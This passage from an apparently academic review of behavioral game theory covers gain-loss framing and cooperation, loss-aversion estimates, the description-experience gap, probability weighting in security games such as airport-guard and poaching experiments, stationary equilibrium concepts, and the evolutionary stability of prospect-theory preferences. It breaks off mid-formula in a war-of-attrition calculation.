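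In the first experiment, 81 Dutch students began by dividing points between themselves and a stranger. De Dreu and McCusker used these choices to classify 74 of them as pro-social, individualistic or competitive. In the other two experiments, they created these motives by making a player's number of tickets depend on the sum of both players' points, on the player's own points or on the difference between the two players' points. One of these experiments had 94 Dutch students in the analysis, and 94 American students took part in the other. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

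| Motive | Exp. 1, gains | Exp. 1, losses | Exp. 2, gains | Exp. 2, losses | Exp. 3, gains | Exp. 3, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-social | 53 | 75 | 72 | 89 | 68 | 85 |
| Individualistic | 39 | 14 | 47 | 27 | 30 | 12 |
| Competitive | 17 | 20 | 13 | 20 | 23 | 13 |

Losses made pro-social players cooperate more and individualists cooperate less. The difference for pro-social players in the first experiment was only marginally significant, with nine people in each group. None of the differences for competitive players was significant, perhaps because they cooperated so little to begin with.

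De Dreu and McCusker explain this by loss aversion. If losses count double, the difference in value between the two actions doubles, which makes the better action more obvious. But doubling every value does not change which action is better, so a player who always picks the better one would behave the same way in both frames. The explanation works only if people make errors, and make fewer of them when more is at stake.

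The data allow a rough check of loss aversion. For a pro-social player, cooperating adds 2 points to the joint total whatever the other player does, and for an individualist, defecting adds 1 point to her own. In a common model of noisy choice, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better action is proportional to its advantage in value. Ignoring diminishing sensitivity, loss aversion should therefore make this logarithm about 2.25 times as large in the loss frame as in the gain frame. In the second and third experiments, the group averages imply factors of 2.2 and 2.4 for pro-social players, and about 9 and 2.4 for individualists. The factor of 9 comes from a group that cooperated almost half the time in the gain frame, so the logarithm there is close to zero and the ratio is unstable.

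De Dreu and McCusker also used motives to explain why earlier results on framing in dilemmas and negotiations conflicted. Of 18 such results, 8 showed less cooperation with losses, 4 showed more, and 6 showed no difference. The instructions told people to look after their own outcomes in 7 of the 8 cases with less cooperation, and were neutral in all 6 with no difference. However, two judges inferred the motives from the published instructions, and De Dreu and McCusker call the analysis "more suggestive than conclusive".

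*Differences in cooperation between social dilemmas of gain and loss*, by Sun, Guo and colleagues, reports three studies of the prisoner's dilemma in which people cooperated less with losses than with gains. In the loss version, each player lost 1 token if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player lost 3 and the defector lost nothing. *The Role of Framing Effect and Social Value Orientation in Cooperation* (Grežo and Pilárik, 2023) cites a meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet and colleagues in which people's social motives made more difference in loss-framed dilemmas than in gain-framed ones.

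Grežo and Pilárik's own experiment did not show the interaction. After each of nine repeated decisions in two dilemmas, 79 Slovak students received a positively or negatively worded account of what had happened to the group's resources. The wording had no significant effect on cooperation, either overall or for people with particular motives. With 79 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The framing was also in the feedback, so the students may not have seen their own payoffs as losses.

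Losses seem to encourage cooperation in games where cooperating is a risk that could pay off. In *Cooperating over losses and competing over gains*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2016) used the traveler's dilemma, in which two travelers each claim compensation for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower of the two claims, plus a bonus for the lower claimant and minus a penalty for the higher one. Each does best by claiming slightly less than the other, so in the only equilibrium both claim the minimum. But a high claim is a sensible gamble for someone who expects the other to claim a lot too.

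Subjects cooperated substantially more over losses than over gains. Ispano and Schwardmann attribute this to changes in risk preferences and in how strategically people reason. The change in risk preferences fits the 1992 value function, although no risk preference makes a selfish player cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

There is a similar split in trust games, where a first player decides whether to trust a second, who then decides whether to repay that trust. Evans and van Beest, in *Gain-loss framing effects in dilemmas of trust and reciprocity*, collected 7,464 trust decisions from 359 people and 2,723 reciprocity decisions from 221 people. Loss framing raised average trust but left average reciprocity unchanged. This fits a change in risk attitudes, because only the first player faces a risk.

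They also found that, with losses, decisions to trust depended less on expected value, and decisions to reciprocate depended less on the temptation to betray. This is harder to reconcile with De Dreu and McCusker's findings. If losses simply made differences in value seem larger, people should have become more sensitive to both.

### Giving, taking and what people expect of others

In a public-goods game, each member of a group divides tokens between a private account and a group account that benefits everyone. Economists often vary the frame by asking people either to give to the group account or to take from it. In 1995 James Andreoni ran a related comparison over ten rounds with changing groups. He described the same choice either as investing in something that helps the others or as investing in something that harms them. People contributed about twice as much when the description stressed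 helping.

This is unreliable evidence about losses because studies disagree about which frame is the loss frame. De Dreu and McCusker class giving as the loss frame, because givers part with their own assets, and cite several studies in which people cooperated less when giving than when taking. Andreoni's subjects cooperated more when the choice was framed as a contribution. Grežo and Pilárik list both Andreoni's result and one of the studies De Dreu and McCusker cite, by Marilynn Brewer and Roderick Kramer, as cases in which a negative frame reduced cooperation. In total, they list 16 studies with that result and 16 with little, mixed or no effect. Because "negative" can refer to the giver's loss or to the harm done to others, we can learn little about loss aversion from this count.

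De Dreu and McCusker avoided these games for this reason. They add that giving evokes a norm of sacrifice and taking evokes a norm of selfishness. A norm can affect behavior by changing what people expect of each other, without changing how anyone values money.

Two studies from 2011 and 2012 support this explanation for verbal frames. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found more cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" than in the same game called the "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when only one player made a choice or when the players moved in sequence. If the name had made people want to cooperate, it should have kept its effect in those cases. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name affects beliefs and helps people coordinate. Martin Dufwenberg, Simon Gächter and Heike Hennig-Schmidt found that frames in a public-goods game changed both what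 people expected others to contribute and what they thought others expected of them, and that contributions moved with these beliefs.

Beliefs are a less likely explanation for De Dreu and McCusker's results. In their first two experiments, they asked players before each decision how likely the other was to cooperate. The gain or loss frame had no significant effect on the answers, and the interaction between frame and motive remained after they controlled for the answers. They left the question out of the third experiment in case it had influenced play, and the interaction appeared again.

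The two accounts therefore apply to different parts of the evidence. A name such as "Community Game" does not change the payoffs, so it can affect play only through beliefs or norms. Subtracting a constant from the payoffs can directly change how players value them, as it seems to have done for Wen's column players. It can also change beliefs, as Cachon and Camerer argue for coordination games, where the effect on beliefs may matter more.

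### The size of loss aversion and a test of the thresholds

The calculations here use the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from 25 students. In a meta-analysis of 607 estimates from 150 articles, Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai, Ferdinand Vieider and Colin Camerer found a slightly lower mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.8 to 2.1.

The change affects some results more than others. With a reference point of 4, the threshold for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 4, 1 and 0 rises only from 0.14 to 0.16, still well below the 0.25 under expected utility. Shalev's result for a game with a known end is more sensitive. If gains don't count, it requires a loss aversion coefficient of at least 2. The mean of 1.955 is slightly below that, although the interval includes 2.

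Some critics doubt that there is a general loss-aversion coefficient. *The case against loss aversion*, by Collins, discusses an article in which David Gal and Derek Rucker argue that losses do not, on balance, have more impact than gains. In one experiment Gal and Rucker cite, about 20 percent of people put all their funds on an even bet with a lower expected value than the safe option, and about as many put everything on the safe option. In 2013 Eyal Ert and Ido Erev listed conditions that make apparently loss-averse choices more common, including high stakes and large numbers on the screen.

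A subject who plays dozens of rounds of a repeated game in the laboratory for an ordinary payment has only a small amount at stake in each round. A reference point of 4 makes cooperation easier than under risk-neutral expected utility only if the loss-aversion coefficient at those stakes exceeds about 1.14.

De Dreu and McCusker's experiments can't test these thresholds, since their players never saw each other's moves. A test needs a random end, several continuation probabilities and at least two frames. Payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would suit it better than 5, 4, 1 and 0, because the thresholds lie farther apart and the games last longer. Under risk-neutral expected utility, the threshold is 0.50 in every frame. With the 1992 value function and a reference point of zero, the shifts should matter:

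| Payoffs | Amount paid in advance each round | Predicted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 1, 0, −1, −2 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 0, −1, −2, −3 | 3 | 0.54 |

At a continuation probability of 0.4, cooperation should be an equilibrium only in the middle row. A general dislike of negative numbers would not easily produce this pattern, because cooperation should stop being an equilibrium when one more payoff becomes a loss. The threshold in the middle row is 1/(1 + λ), since one unit gained by defecting has a value of 1 and one unit lost in punishment has a value of −λ. This threshold would be 0.34 at the meta-analytic mean of λ and 0.50 without loss aversion. The continuation probability at which subjects begin to cooperate would therefore give an estimate of λ, provided that they do not also distort the chance of another round.

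## Experiments on probability weighting in repeated games

The threshold for cooperation gives an estimate of loss aversion alone only if players do not distort the probability of another round. Whether they distort it may depend on how they learn it. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments read each probability before choosing. In a repeated game, the experimenter may announce the continuation probability, but players also see how long games last, and they can learn how often a partner defects only by playing.

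### Described and experienced chances

Psychologists call a choice a "decision from description" when a person bases it on probabilities they have read. *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) defines decisions from experience as choices that follow from a person's preferences and are shaped by repeated feedback.

Experimenters study decisions from experience in three ways. In 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev had people draw repeatedly from options they knew nothing about, and every draw paid money. In a variant with full feedback, people also see what the option they passed over would have paid. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Barron, Elke Weber and Erev let people draw for free, as often as they liked, before making a single choice for money. A repeated game is closest to the full-feedback variant, because a player who knows the payoff matrix and sees her opponent's move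 can work out what her other action would have earned.

The table shows how often people in the 2004 experiment chose the risky option when they had read the probabilities and when they had drawn samples.

| Risky option | Safe option | Rare outcome | Took the risk, description | Took the risk, experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 | 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 | 0 | 36% | 88% |
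| 10% chance of −32 | −3 | −32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of −4 | −3 | 0 | 72% | 44% |

When probabilities are described, choices mostly fit the 1992 weights. For example, people refuse the 80 percent chance of 4 as if they gave too much weight to the 20 percent chance of nothing. After sampling, all these attitudes shift the other way. People act as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than its probability warrants, while most game theorists who use prospect theory assume the reverse.

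*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) includes 80 data sets that used the sampling design, in which 4,400 people made 45,239 decisions from experience. A comparison group of 2,208 people made 31,353 decisions from description. Choices consistent with underweighting the rare outcome were 9.7 percentage points more common after experience than after description. By another measure, the share of choices that cumulative prospect theory with standard parameters predicted correctly was 13.4 percentage points lower after experience.

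The gap was much larger when one option was safe (about 20 points) than when both were risky (about 7.5 points). So we should expect it to matter more in a stag hunt, or in the parking game, where paying the fee is a safe action, than in Ochs' game, where both of the row player's actions are gambles.

### Sampling error and weighting

People may neglect rare events because they have not seen them. In the sampling experiments, people stopped early, after a median of 14 draws across both options when one option was safe. Suppose seven of those draws come from an option with a 5 percent chance of a large prize. About 70 percent of people will never see the prize, and the rest will see it in at least one of their seven draws, or 14 percent. The observed frequency is correct on average across people, but most people see no prize at all. Even if they weight their own samples perfectly, they will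 seem to underweight rare events to an experimenter who knows the true probability.

Wulff and colleagues found that people had missed at least one possible outcome in 36 percent of trials, but this does not fully explain the gap. Other researchers had tried to remove sampling error by raising the stakes, requiring a hundred draws, or dealing outcomes without replacement so that the sample matched the true probabilities. The gap in those tests ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points, with a weighted average of 14.8. Wulff and colleagues also picked out 3,681 trials in which the observed frequency happened to lie within a tenth of the true probability. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data to examine separately.

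The rest of the description-experience gap could come from a different weighting function, but estimates of that function disagree badly. Of the 32 analyses tabulated by Wulff and colleagues, 12 found underweighting of rare events, 14 found overweighting, and the other six found linear weights, weaker overweighting, or nothing definite. Two teams fitted different models to the same data and reached opposite conclusions. In *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found that the gap reverses once they control for sampling biases, with stronger overweighting after experience than after description.

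Some of this disagreement comes from the problems that researchers chose. When Wulff and colleagues fitted the 1992 formula separately to problems with a safe option and problems with two risky options, the weighting function for decisions from experience was roughly linear in the first group and had the familiar shape in the second. Choices from experience can also be explained without probability weights, if people pick the option with the higher average payoff in their draws. This rule fitted 66 percent of choices from experience among people who had seen every outcome and 89 percent among those who had not. Only 55 percent of choices from description maximized expected value. If players in a long repeated game apply the same rule to their own past payoffs, they will act much like risk-neutral expected-utility players with slightly limited data.

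Recency, the tendency to rely on the latest outcomes, is a third candidate. Wulff and colleagues found it only where people decided for themselves when to stop sampling. Players in a repeated game with a random end don't choose when to stop, so this effect may not carry over to them.

All of this could affect the threshold for cooperation, because the 1992 weights lowered it to about 0.14 partly by adding weight to rounds that players seldom reach. At a continuation probability of 0.14, a game has a 2 percent chance of reaching a third round, and a subject who plays twenty such games has about a two-thirds chance of never seeing one. She may overweight the third round if she relies on the stated probability, but ignore it if she relies on her own experience.

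### Guards and attackers

Researchers can study probability weighting against an opponent more closely in security games. A defender with too few guards to cover every target assigns them at random, and an attacker who knows the probabilities, but not that day's assignment, picks a target. Computer scientists have used this model to build scheduling systems for airport police, and most of the early systems assumed that attackers maximize expected utility.

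In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) tested that assumption with an online game in which three guards protected eight gates, modeled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Players saw the chance that each gate was guarded, the reward for opening it unguarded, and the penalty for being caught. In one example, a gate with a 0.59 chance of a guard, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3 is worth 1.5 points on average, but a prospect-theory attacker with standard parameters values it at about −0.5 because of loss aversion.

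The main rival to prospect theory was quantal response, a model of noisy choice. An attacker chooses gate i with probability

e^(βUᵢ) / (e^(βU₁) + e^(βU₂) + … + e^(βU₈)),

where Uᵢ is the gate's expected payoff and β measures precision. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she approaches a perfect best reply. Yang and colleagues estimated β at 0.55 from a preliminary experiment in which 80 people each played 35 games. At that value, a gate worth one point more than another attracts 1.7 times as many attacks.

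In the main experiment, each person played 40 games, and at least 80 people played each of 70 combinations of payoffs and guard probabilities. The table compares the models on these new data. The last column shows how far each model's predicted distribution of attacks is from the actual one, where zero is a perfect match.

| Model of the attacker | Players who chose another gate than the most likely one in the model | Distance from the actual distribution |
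|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, no errors | 67% | 0.76 |
| Prospect theory, standard parameters | 71% | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory, fitted parameters | 71% | 0.81 |
| Quantal response | 67% | 0.22 |
| Quantal response with a bonus for the least guarded gate | 65% | 0.21 |

The right-hand column is an unfair comparison. Yang and colleagues gave their prospect-theory attacker no noise, so the model predicts that everyone attacks the same gate, and any model that spreads the attacks across gates will look better. The middle column is fairer because it compares only each model's top choice, and prospect theory still does slightly worse than plain expected utility. Fitting prospect theory's parameters to the preliminary data did not help.

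For a defender, noise in attackers' choices matters more than probability weighting. About 10 percent of players attacked one gate that offered a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10. Defenses that assumed no one would attack this gate left it almost unguarded and did worse as a result. Guard schedules based on quantal response, which allows for noisy choices, earned the defender significantly more than the plain prospect-theory schedule with standard parameters in all seven sets of payoffs.

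In the fitted model, attackers favor the least guarded gate as if attacking it offered about 1.3 extra points of expected payoff, which may reflect something like probability weighting. People who overweight near-certain success would behave this way. But players learned their results only at the end of the session, so the experiment covers only described probabilities and provides no evidence about learning. Yang and colleagues also restricted the weighting exponent to values below 1, so their estimate could not have shown underweighting of small chances.

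### An S-shaped curve

In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) had the same people play the game repeatedly. Players were poachers who set a snare in one of 25 cells of a wildlife park, where nine rangers each guarded one cell. A colored map showed the chance that a ranger was guarding each cell. Each group played five rounds, which took 2.3 weeks on average, and about 38 people per group finished all five. After each round, the researchers fitted a model to the attacks so far and used it to choose the rangers' probabilities for the next round.

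Kar and colleagues started from a model by Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), who had tested with 547 people whether modeling attackers was still worthwhile after a cautious method without such a model had beaten quantal response. In this model, an attacker scores each target by adding separate terms for the chance of a guard, the reward and the penalty, rather than multiplying payoffs by probabilities, and then chooses with noise. When Kar and colleagues fitted it to the first round, the coefficient on the chance of a ranger was positive, which would mean that poachers preferred better-protected cells. The players actually avoided heavily guarded cells, but chose moderately protected cells about as readily as lightly protected ones.

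To capture this, Kar and colleagues replaced the chance p of a ranger with a weight

f(p) = a·p^γ / (a·p^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

An exponent γ below 1 gives a curve like the 1992 one, and an exponent above 1 gives the opposite, an S-shaped curve that underweights small probabilities and overweights large ones. The estimates of γ were above 1, and the coefficient on the chance of a ranger became negative, as expected. For one group's first round, the estimates were a = 1.2 and γ = 1.6, which give the weights in the last column.

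| Probability | 1992 weight on a loss | Weight in the poaching game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

If players weighted the continuation probability by the poachers' curve, the threshold for cooperation would move the other way. With a linear value function, and with f in place of the 1992 function, the same sum as before gives a threshold of about 0.33 in the prisoner's dilemma, against 0.25 under expected utility. Whether weighting raises or lowers the threshold therefore depends on which curve is right.

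The description-experience gap is a poor explanation for the S-shape, because the curve already had this shape in the first round and hardly changed through the fourth. The map also showed players the probabilities, so they did not need to estimate them from a few snares.

The curve may not be a weighting function in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. In prospect theory, the weight on being caught multiplies the value of the penalty. Here f(p) is a separate term in the sum, so it describes how much an extra ranger deters people, whatever they stand to lose. It is also hard to separate a player's liking for animals from her response to rangers, because in the first round the rangers used the most cautious strategy, which guards cells with many animals more heavily. I take the curve as good evidence that a straight line fits badly, but as weak evidence about how people treat a small chance of a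 loss.

*Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also reports that allowing for nonlinear probability weights improved the fit, but that the form of the weights contradicted prospect theory.

Players in the poaching game responded to feedback. In the next round, 75 percent of those whose snare succeeded chose a cell similar in animals, distance, penalty and the chance of a ranger, compared with 52 percent of those caught by a ranger. An expected-utility player who trusts the map has no reason to react to one lucky or unlucky draw. But some of the difference would appear even if no one reacted, because people who habitually pick lightly guarded cells both succeed more often and keep choosing such cells.

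A model's good fit in one round was also a poor guide to its performance in the next. On one of the maps, rangers who followed the model with probability weighting but no adjustment for past successes lost 5.26 points per attack in the second round. Those who followed the cautious strategy lost 0.18, and those who followed a fuller model, which discounted early data and accounted for players' successes and failures, lost 0.10. The fuller model performed best throughout the five rounds.

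### Games with only a mixed equilibrium

Players in games such as matching pennies have to learn each other's probabilities, whereas the attacker in a security game sees them before moving. Experimenters can also check the players' mixes directly. Jack Ochs ran such games in 1995. In the version discussed earlier, the row player gets 4 for Top against Left and 1 for Bottom against Right, and the column player gets 1 in the other two cells. Ochs varied only the row player's large payoff.

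As before, the column player mixes only if w(1 − p) = w(p), where p is the probability that the row player chooses Top, so p = 1/2 with or without probability weighting. This condition does not depend on the row player's payoff of 4. If that payoff rises to 9 or 100, the column player chooses Left less often in equilibrium, but the row player still chooses Top half the time.

Ochs' row players chose Top more than half the time when its payoff was high, although the prediction was half. Column players chose Left more often than the 20 percent that expected utility predicts, and the 1992 weights lower that prediction to 12 percent. The poachers' S-shaped curve would raise it to about 30 percent, which is the right direction, but it would still wrongly predict that row players choose Top half the time.

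Several other equilibrium concepts let a player's own payoff affect her mixed strategy. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, compared five concepts, including Nash equilibrium.

In a quantal response equilibrium, both players choose with noise, as the attackers did, and each player's expected payoffs depend on the other's actual noisy mix. The row player therefore chooses Top more often than Bottom whenever Top has the higher expected payoff, which it does here because the column player's noise keeps Left frequent enough.

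Impulse balance, which Reinhard Selten devised, is a theory about regret after each round. A player who sees that her other action would have paid more feels an impulse toward it, as large as the difference. In equilibrium, the expected impulses in the two directions are equal. In Ochs' game, choosing Top against Right gives the row player an impulse of 1 toward Bottom, and choosing Bottom against Left gives her an impulse of 4 toward Top. With q as the probability of Left, her impulses balance when

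p·(1 − q)·1 = (1 − p)·q·4.

The column player's impulses are all of size 1, so they balance when q·p = (1 − q)·(1 − p). Solving the two equations gives p = 2/3 and q = 1/3.

Loss aversion changes the size of the impulses. The reference point is the most that a player can guarantee with a single action, and any part of an impulse that represents a loss below it counts double. In Ochs' game the guarantee is 0 and no payoff is lower, so the doubling has no effect. It does matter in the earlier game where Bottom gives 3 against Left and 1 against Right. The row player can guarantee 1 there, so getting 0 from Top is a loss. The impulse toward Bottom therefore counts as 2, and her probability of Top falls from 0.50 to 0.41. Mixed equilibrium rules out this kind of reference-point effect on a player's own behavior.

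In the two remaining concepts, players rely on small samples. In an action-sampling equilibrium, each player looks at seven of the opponent's past moves and chooses the best reply to them. In a payoff-sampling equilibrium, she compares six past payoffs from each of her own actions. For the row player in Ochs' game, Top is the better reply if Left turns up at least twice in seven moves. The table gives the predictions for two sizes of her large payoff. The precision β = 3 for quantal response is only illustrative.

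| Concept | Top, payoff 4 | Left, payoff 4 | Top, payoff 9 | Left, payoff 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| CPT equilibrium in beliefs | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Quantal response, β = 3 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Action sampling, seven moves | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Impulse balance | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The action-sampling row shows the description-experience gap in a game. Its players correctly weight what they observe and have no preference for long shots. Their small samples alone are enough to raise the frequencies of both Top and Left above the Nash prediction.

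Selten and Chmura tested the five concepts on 12 games with a single, fully mixed equilibrium. They ran 108 separate groups, each with four row and four column players, and randomly rematched the players within each group for 200 rounds. This gave players little scope for trigger strategies and ample time to learn. In the original ranking, impulse balance fitted best, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash equilibrium. The gap between impulse balance and payoff sampling was not statistically significant.

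Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in a comment on *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, corrected errors in its calculations, which changed the ranking. They found that Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst and that the other four concepts do about equally well. They also examined earlier experiments in which loss aversion matters more. Only impulse balance has loss aversion built in. When they added it to the other concepts, apart from Nash, these overtook impulse balance.

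In their reply, *Stationary concepts for experimental 2 X 2 games*, Selten, Chmura and Goerg accepted the corrections but still concluded that the two sampling concepts beat quantal response and that impulse balance, which has no parameter to fit, does at least as well as quantal response.

Both sides agree that Nash equilibrium with expected utility ranks last, and evidence from previous experiments favors some loss aversion. Nobody in this exchange tested probability weighting. Weighting alone would probably not have helped much, since in an equilibrium in beliefs it does not fix the main failure in Ochs' game. A model combining weighting with noisy choice would be a better test.

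### Weighting without risk

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) challenges even the evidence from described probabilities. Oprea asked people to value lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. If the lottery is a 10 percent chance of $25, its mirror pays 10 percent of $25, or $2.50, for sure. A mirror involves no chance and no loss, so neither probability weighting nor loss aversion can apply. Yet people's valuations of mirrors showed the patterns usually attributed to both, often as strongly as their valuations of lotteries did, and the people who showed these patterns in one task tended to show them in the other. Oprea concluded that much of what we call risk preference comes from the difficulty of working out a value from separate parts.

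In a comment on *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Banki and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the paper's data and attributed its results to a confusing design. Three quarters of the subjects had made errors on the comprehension questions, and these subjects chose clearly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as subjects in previous studies.

Such noise can imitate probability weighting. Suppose people can state any value from $0 to $25, and one in five answers at random, averaging $12.50. If everyone else is exactly right, the average stated value is $4.50 for a mirror worth $2.50 and $20.50 for one worth $22.50. Small shares then look overweighted and large ones underweighted, even though no one applied any weighting. The revised abstract that the critics circulated as *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* reports that the subjects who probably understood the task valued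 mirrors at their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

Oprea answered that these criticisms refute claims he had not made, and that he argues only that complexity influences how people value lotteries. His shorter *Reply to Data Colada* adds that he had not proposed to replace prospect theory. In his view, the theory has always been a description of behavior, and the open question is what it describes.

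The two sides are therefore closer than the titles suggest, but the difference matters for games. A player's taste for long shots should carry over from one game to the next, whereas weights that reflect trouble with a calculation should depend on how the experimenter displays the payoffs and fade once the player has seen what each action earns. The critics' result favors a real response to risk, but it rests on the quarter of subjects who passed the comprehension questions. The majority who failed may be more typical of people who face an unfamiliar payoff matrix for the first time.

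There is little doubt that people tend to seek risk when gains are unlikely and avoid it when losses are unlikely. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, estimates that dozens of studies, possibly hundreds, have replicated these patterns. In the largest direct test, in 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results held for 94 percent of the items, although some effects were smaller. The participants read each probability, answered each question once and never saw an outcome, so their situation was very different from that of a subject in the 200th round of matching pennies.

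## Games between the two kinds of player

In most of these experiments both players were people, so both probably departed from expected utility in similar ways. If only one of them does, we can compare how much each earns, using actual payoffs because the two value the same outcome differently. Someone who weights probabilities and chooses alone can never earn more on average than someone who maximizes the true average. In a game, however, the opponent may respond to her bias, so it isn't necessarily a handicap.

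### How a bias can pay

Rieger (2014), in *Evolutionary stability of prospect theory preferences*, studies players who weight their opponent's probabilities but earn the true average payoff. Westin (2010), in *Summary of the Paper Evolutionary Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences*, works through one of his games:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 2 | −2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

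The game has no pure equilibrium. If both players maximize expected utility, the row player is indifferent between the two rows when 4q − 2(1 − q) = 3q, where q is the probability that the column player chooses Left, so q is 2/3. The column player is indifferent when the row player chooses Top with probability 2/3. Each player earns 2 on average.

Suppose the row player weights probabilities with the 1992 formula and an exponent of 0.5, and has a reference point of 0 and a linear value function. She is indifferent when 4w(q) − 2w(1 − q) = 3w(q), or w(q) = 2w(1 − q). The two weights have the same denominator, so this reduces to (q/(1 − q))^0.5 = 2, and q must be at least 0.8 for her to play Top.

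Suppose a machine plays Left with a fixed probability of 0.7. Top then averages 2.2 per round and Bottom 2.1, but the prospect-theory player chooses Bottom because 0.7 is below her threshold for playing Top, so she earns 0.1 less per round on average.

A column player who responds to her changes the result:

1. If he plays Left with a probability of 0.7, she always plays Bottom.
2. Against Bottom he earns 2 from Left and 0 from Right, so he plays Left more often.
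3. Once Left is more likely than 0.8, she switches to Top, and he does better with Right.
4. The only equilibrium has Left at 0.8 and Top at 2/3.

She now averages 2.8 from Top and 2.4 from Bottom, so she earns 2.67 overall instead of 2. He still earns 2. She could earn 2.8 by always playing Top against his mix, as an unbiased player would, but he would then switch to Right, so her reluctance to play Top keeps him playing Left.

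Loss aversion would help her in the same way. With a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 and no probability weighting, she needs Left to be played with probability 0.82 and earns 2.76.

The same bias hurts the row player in Ochs' game, where weighting lowers her average from 0.80 to 0.68. In both games, weighting pushes her opponent's mix away from one half, so she gains if the action that benefits her is already the likelier one. Left benefits her in both games. It is the likelier action in the other game, but in Ochs' game it is the less likely one, and weighting makes it rarer.

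### Whether the bias would spread

In Rieger's evolutionary model, people in a large population meet at random to play the game, with an equal chance of either role, and those with higher true payoffs multiply. Each pair plays the equilibrium for their two degrees of probability weighting. A degree of weighting is semi-stable if, in a population that shares it, a small group with a weaker bias would earn less than the rest. It is evolutionarily stable if a small group with a stronger bias would also earn less.

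In Westin's example, let s be the probability at which a player is indifferent, which is 2/3 without weighting and 0.8 with an exponent of 0.5, and let t be her opponent's. The example uses the 1979 version of the weights, so s is the same in both roles. She earns 3s + t(3s − 2) as the row player and 2t + 3s(1 − t) as the column player. The terms with t cancel when these are added, so her average over the two roles is 3s, whoever she meets.

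An expected-utility player therefore averages 2 against everyone. A player with a probability-weighting exponent of 0.5 averages 2.4, and one with the 1992 median estimate of 0.61 averages 2.27. More biased players can always invade a population, but less biased players cannot, so no degree of weighting in this game is stable against both. As the bias grows, play moves toward Top and Left, the cell with the highest total payoff.

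This may be why Rieger changed his description of the preferences from "evolutionarily stable" in his 2009 working paper, *Evolutionary stability of prospect theory preferences*, to "(semi-)evolutionarily stable" in the journal version. In both versions, he claims that they are stable against more rational players.

The argument assumes that opponents can see each player's bias and adjust to it. von Widekind (2005), in *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, notes that if nobody can observe preferences, every type faces the same distribution of opponents' actions, and those who maximize the true payoff should do best. In a population with an exponent of 0.5, everyone plays Top and Left with a probability of 0.8. An expected-utility newcomer whom nobody recognizes earns 2.8 by playing Top as the row player and 2.4 by playing Right as the column player. Her average of 2.6 exceeds the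 residents' 2.4, so her type can invade the population.

Repeated play with the same partner can take the place of observation, because the column player can see how often the row player chooses Top and respond without knowing about her bias. The advantage disappears among strangers who meet only once.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticizes models of this family for artificially restricting the strategies that can compete, and it adds players who simply commit to an action. Such a player would succeed here, earning an average of 2.5 compared with the weighters' 2.4. If opponents know that she always plays Bottom as the row player and Left as the column player, they respond with Left and Top respectively, and she earns 3 in the first role and 2 in the second.

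Von Widekind allows a much wider range of preferences and finds that a stable population must reach the highest payoff two players can get by using the same strategy. In his prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 0. Two players using the same strategy do best when each cooperates with probability 2/3, which gives them an average of 3.67. In one stable population, players defect against anyone who does not mix in exactly this way. Against someone who does, they are indifferent between all probabilities of cooperating up to 2/3. These preferences violate expected utility, but no CPT player has them, because she defects whatever she believes about her opponent. So when opponents can see preferences, evolution can favor departures from expected utility without favoring prospect theory.

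Rieger also finds that probability weighting is semi-stable in the war of attrition. In this game, as Nalebuff and Riley (1985) describe it, two contestants want the same prize, competing costs more the longer it lasts, and each must decide when to concede. If the prize is worth V, each unit of time costs each contestant 1, and both maximize expected utility, then in equilibrium each plans to quit by time t with probability 1 − e^(−t/V) and earns zero on average.

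A simplified calculation, which is not Rieger's own, suggests why weighting helps. Suppose one contestant ranks all her outcomes and applies a single function w to the chance of doing at least as well as each. She is indifferent between quitting times only if her weighted chance that the opponent has quit by t equals 1 − e^(−t/V). Where an unbiased contestant needs a 50 percent chance, she needs 64 percent with the 1992 weights for gains. Apart from the first moments, when she overweights a small chance, the opponent therefore has to quit sooner. Her average payoff is

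V·(1 − 2A),

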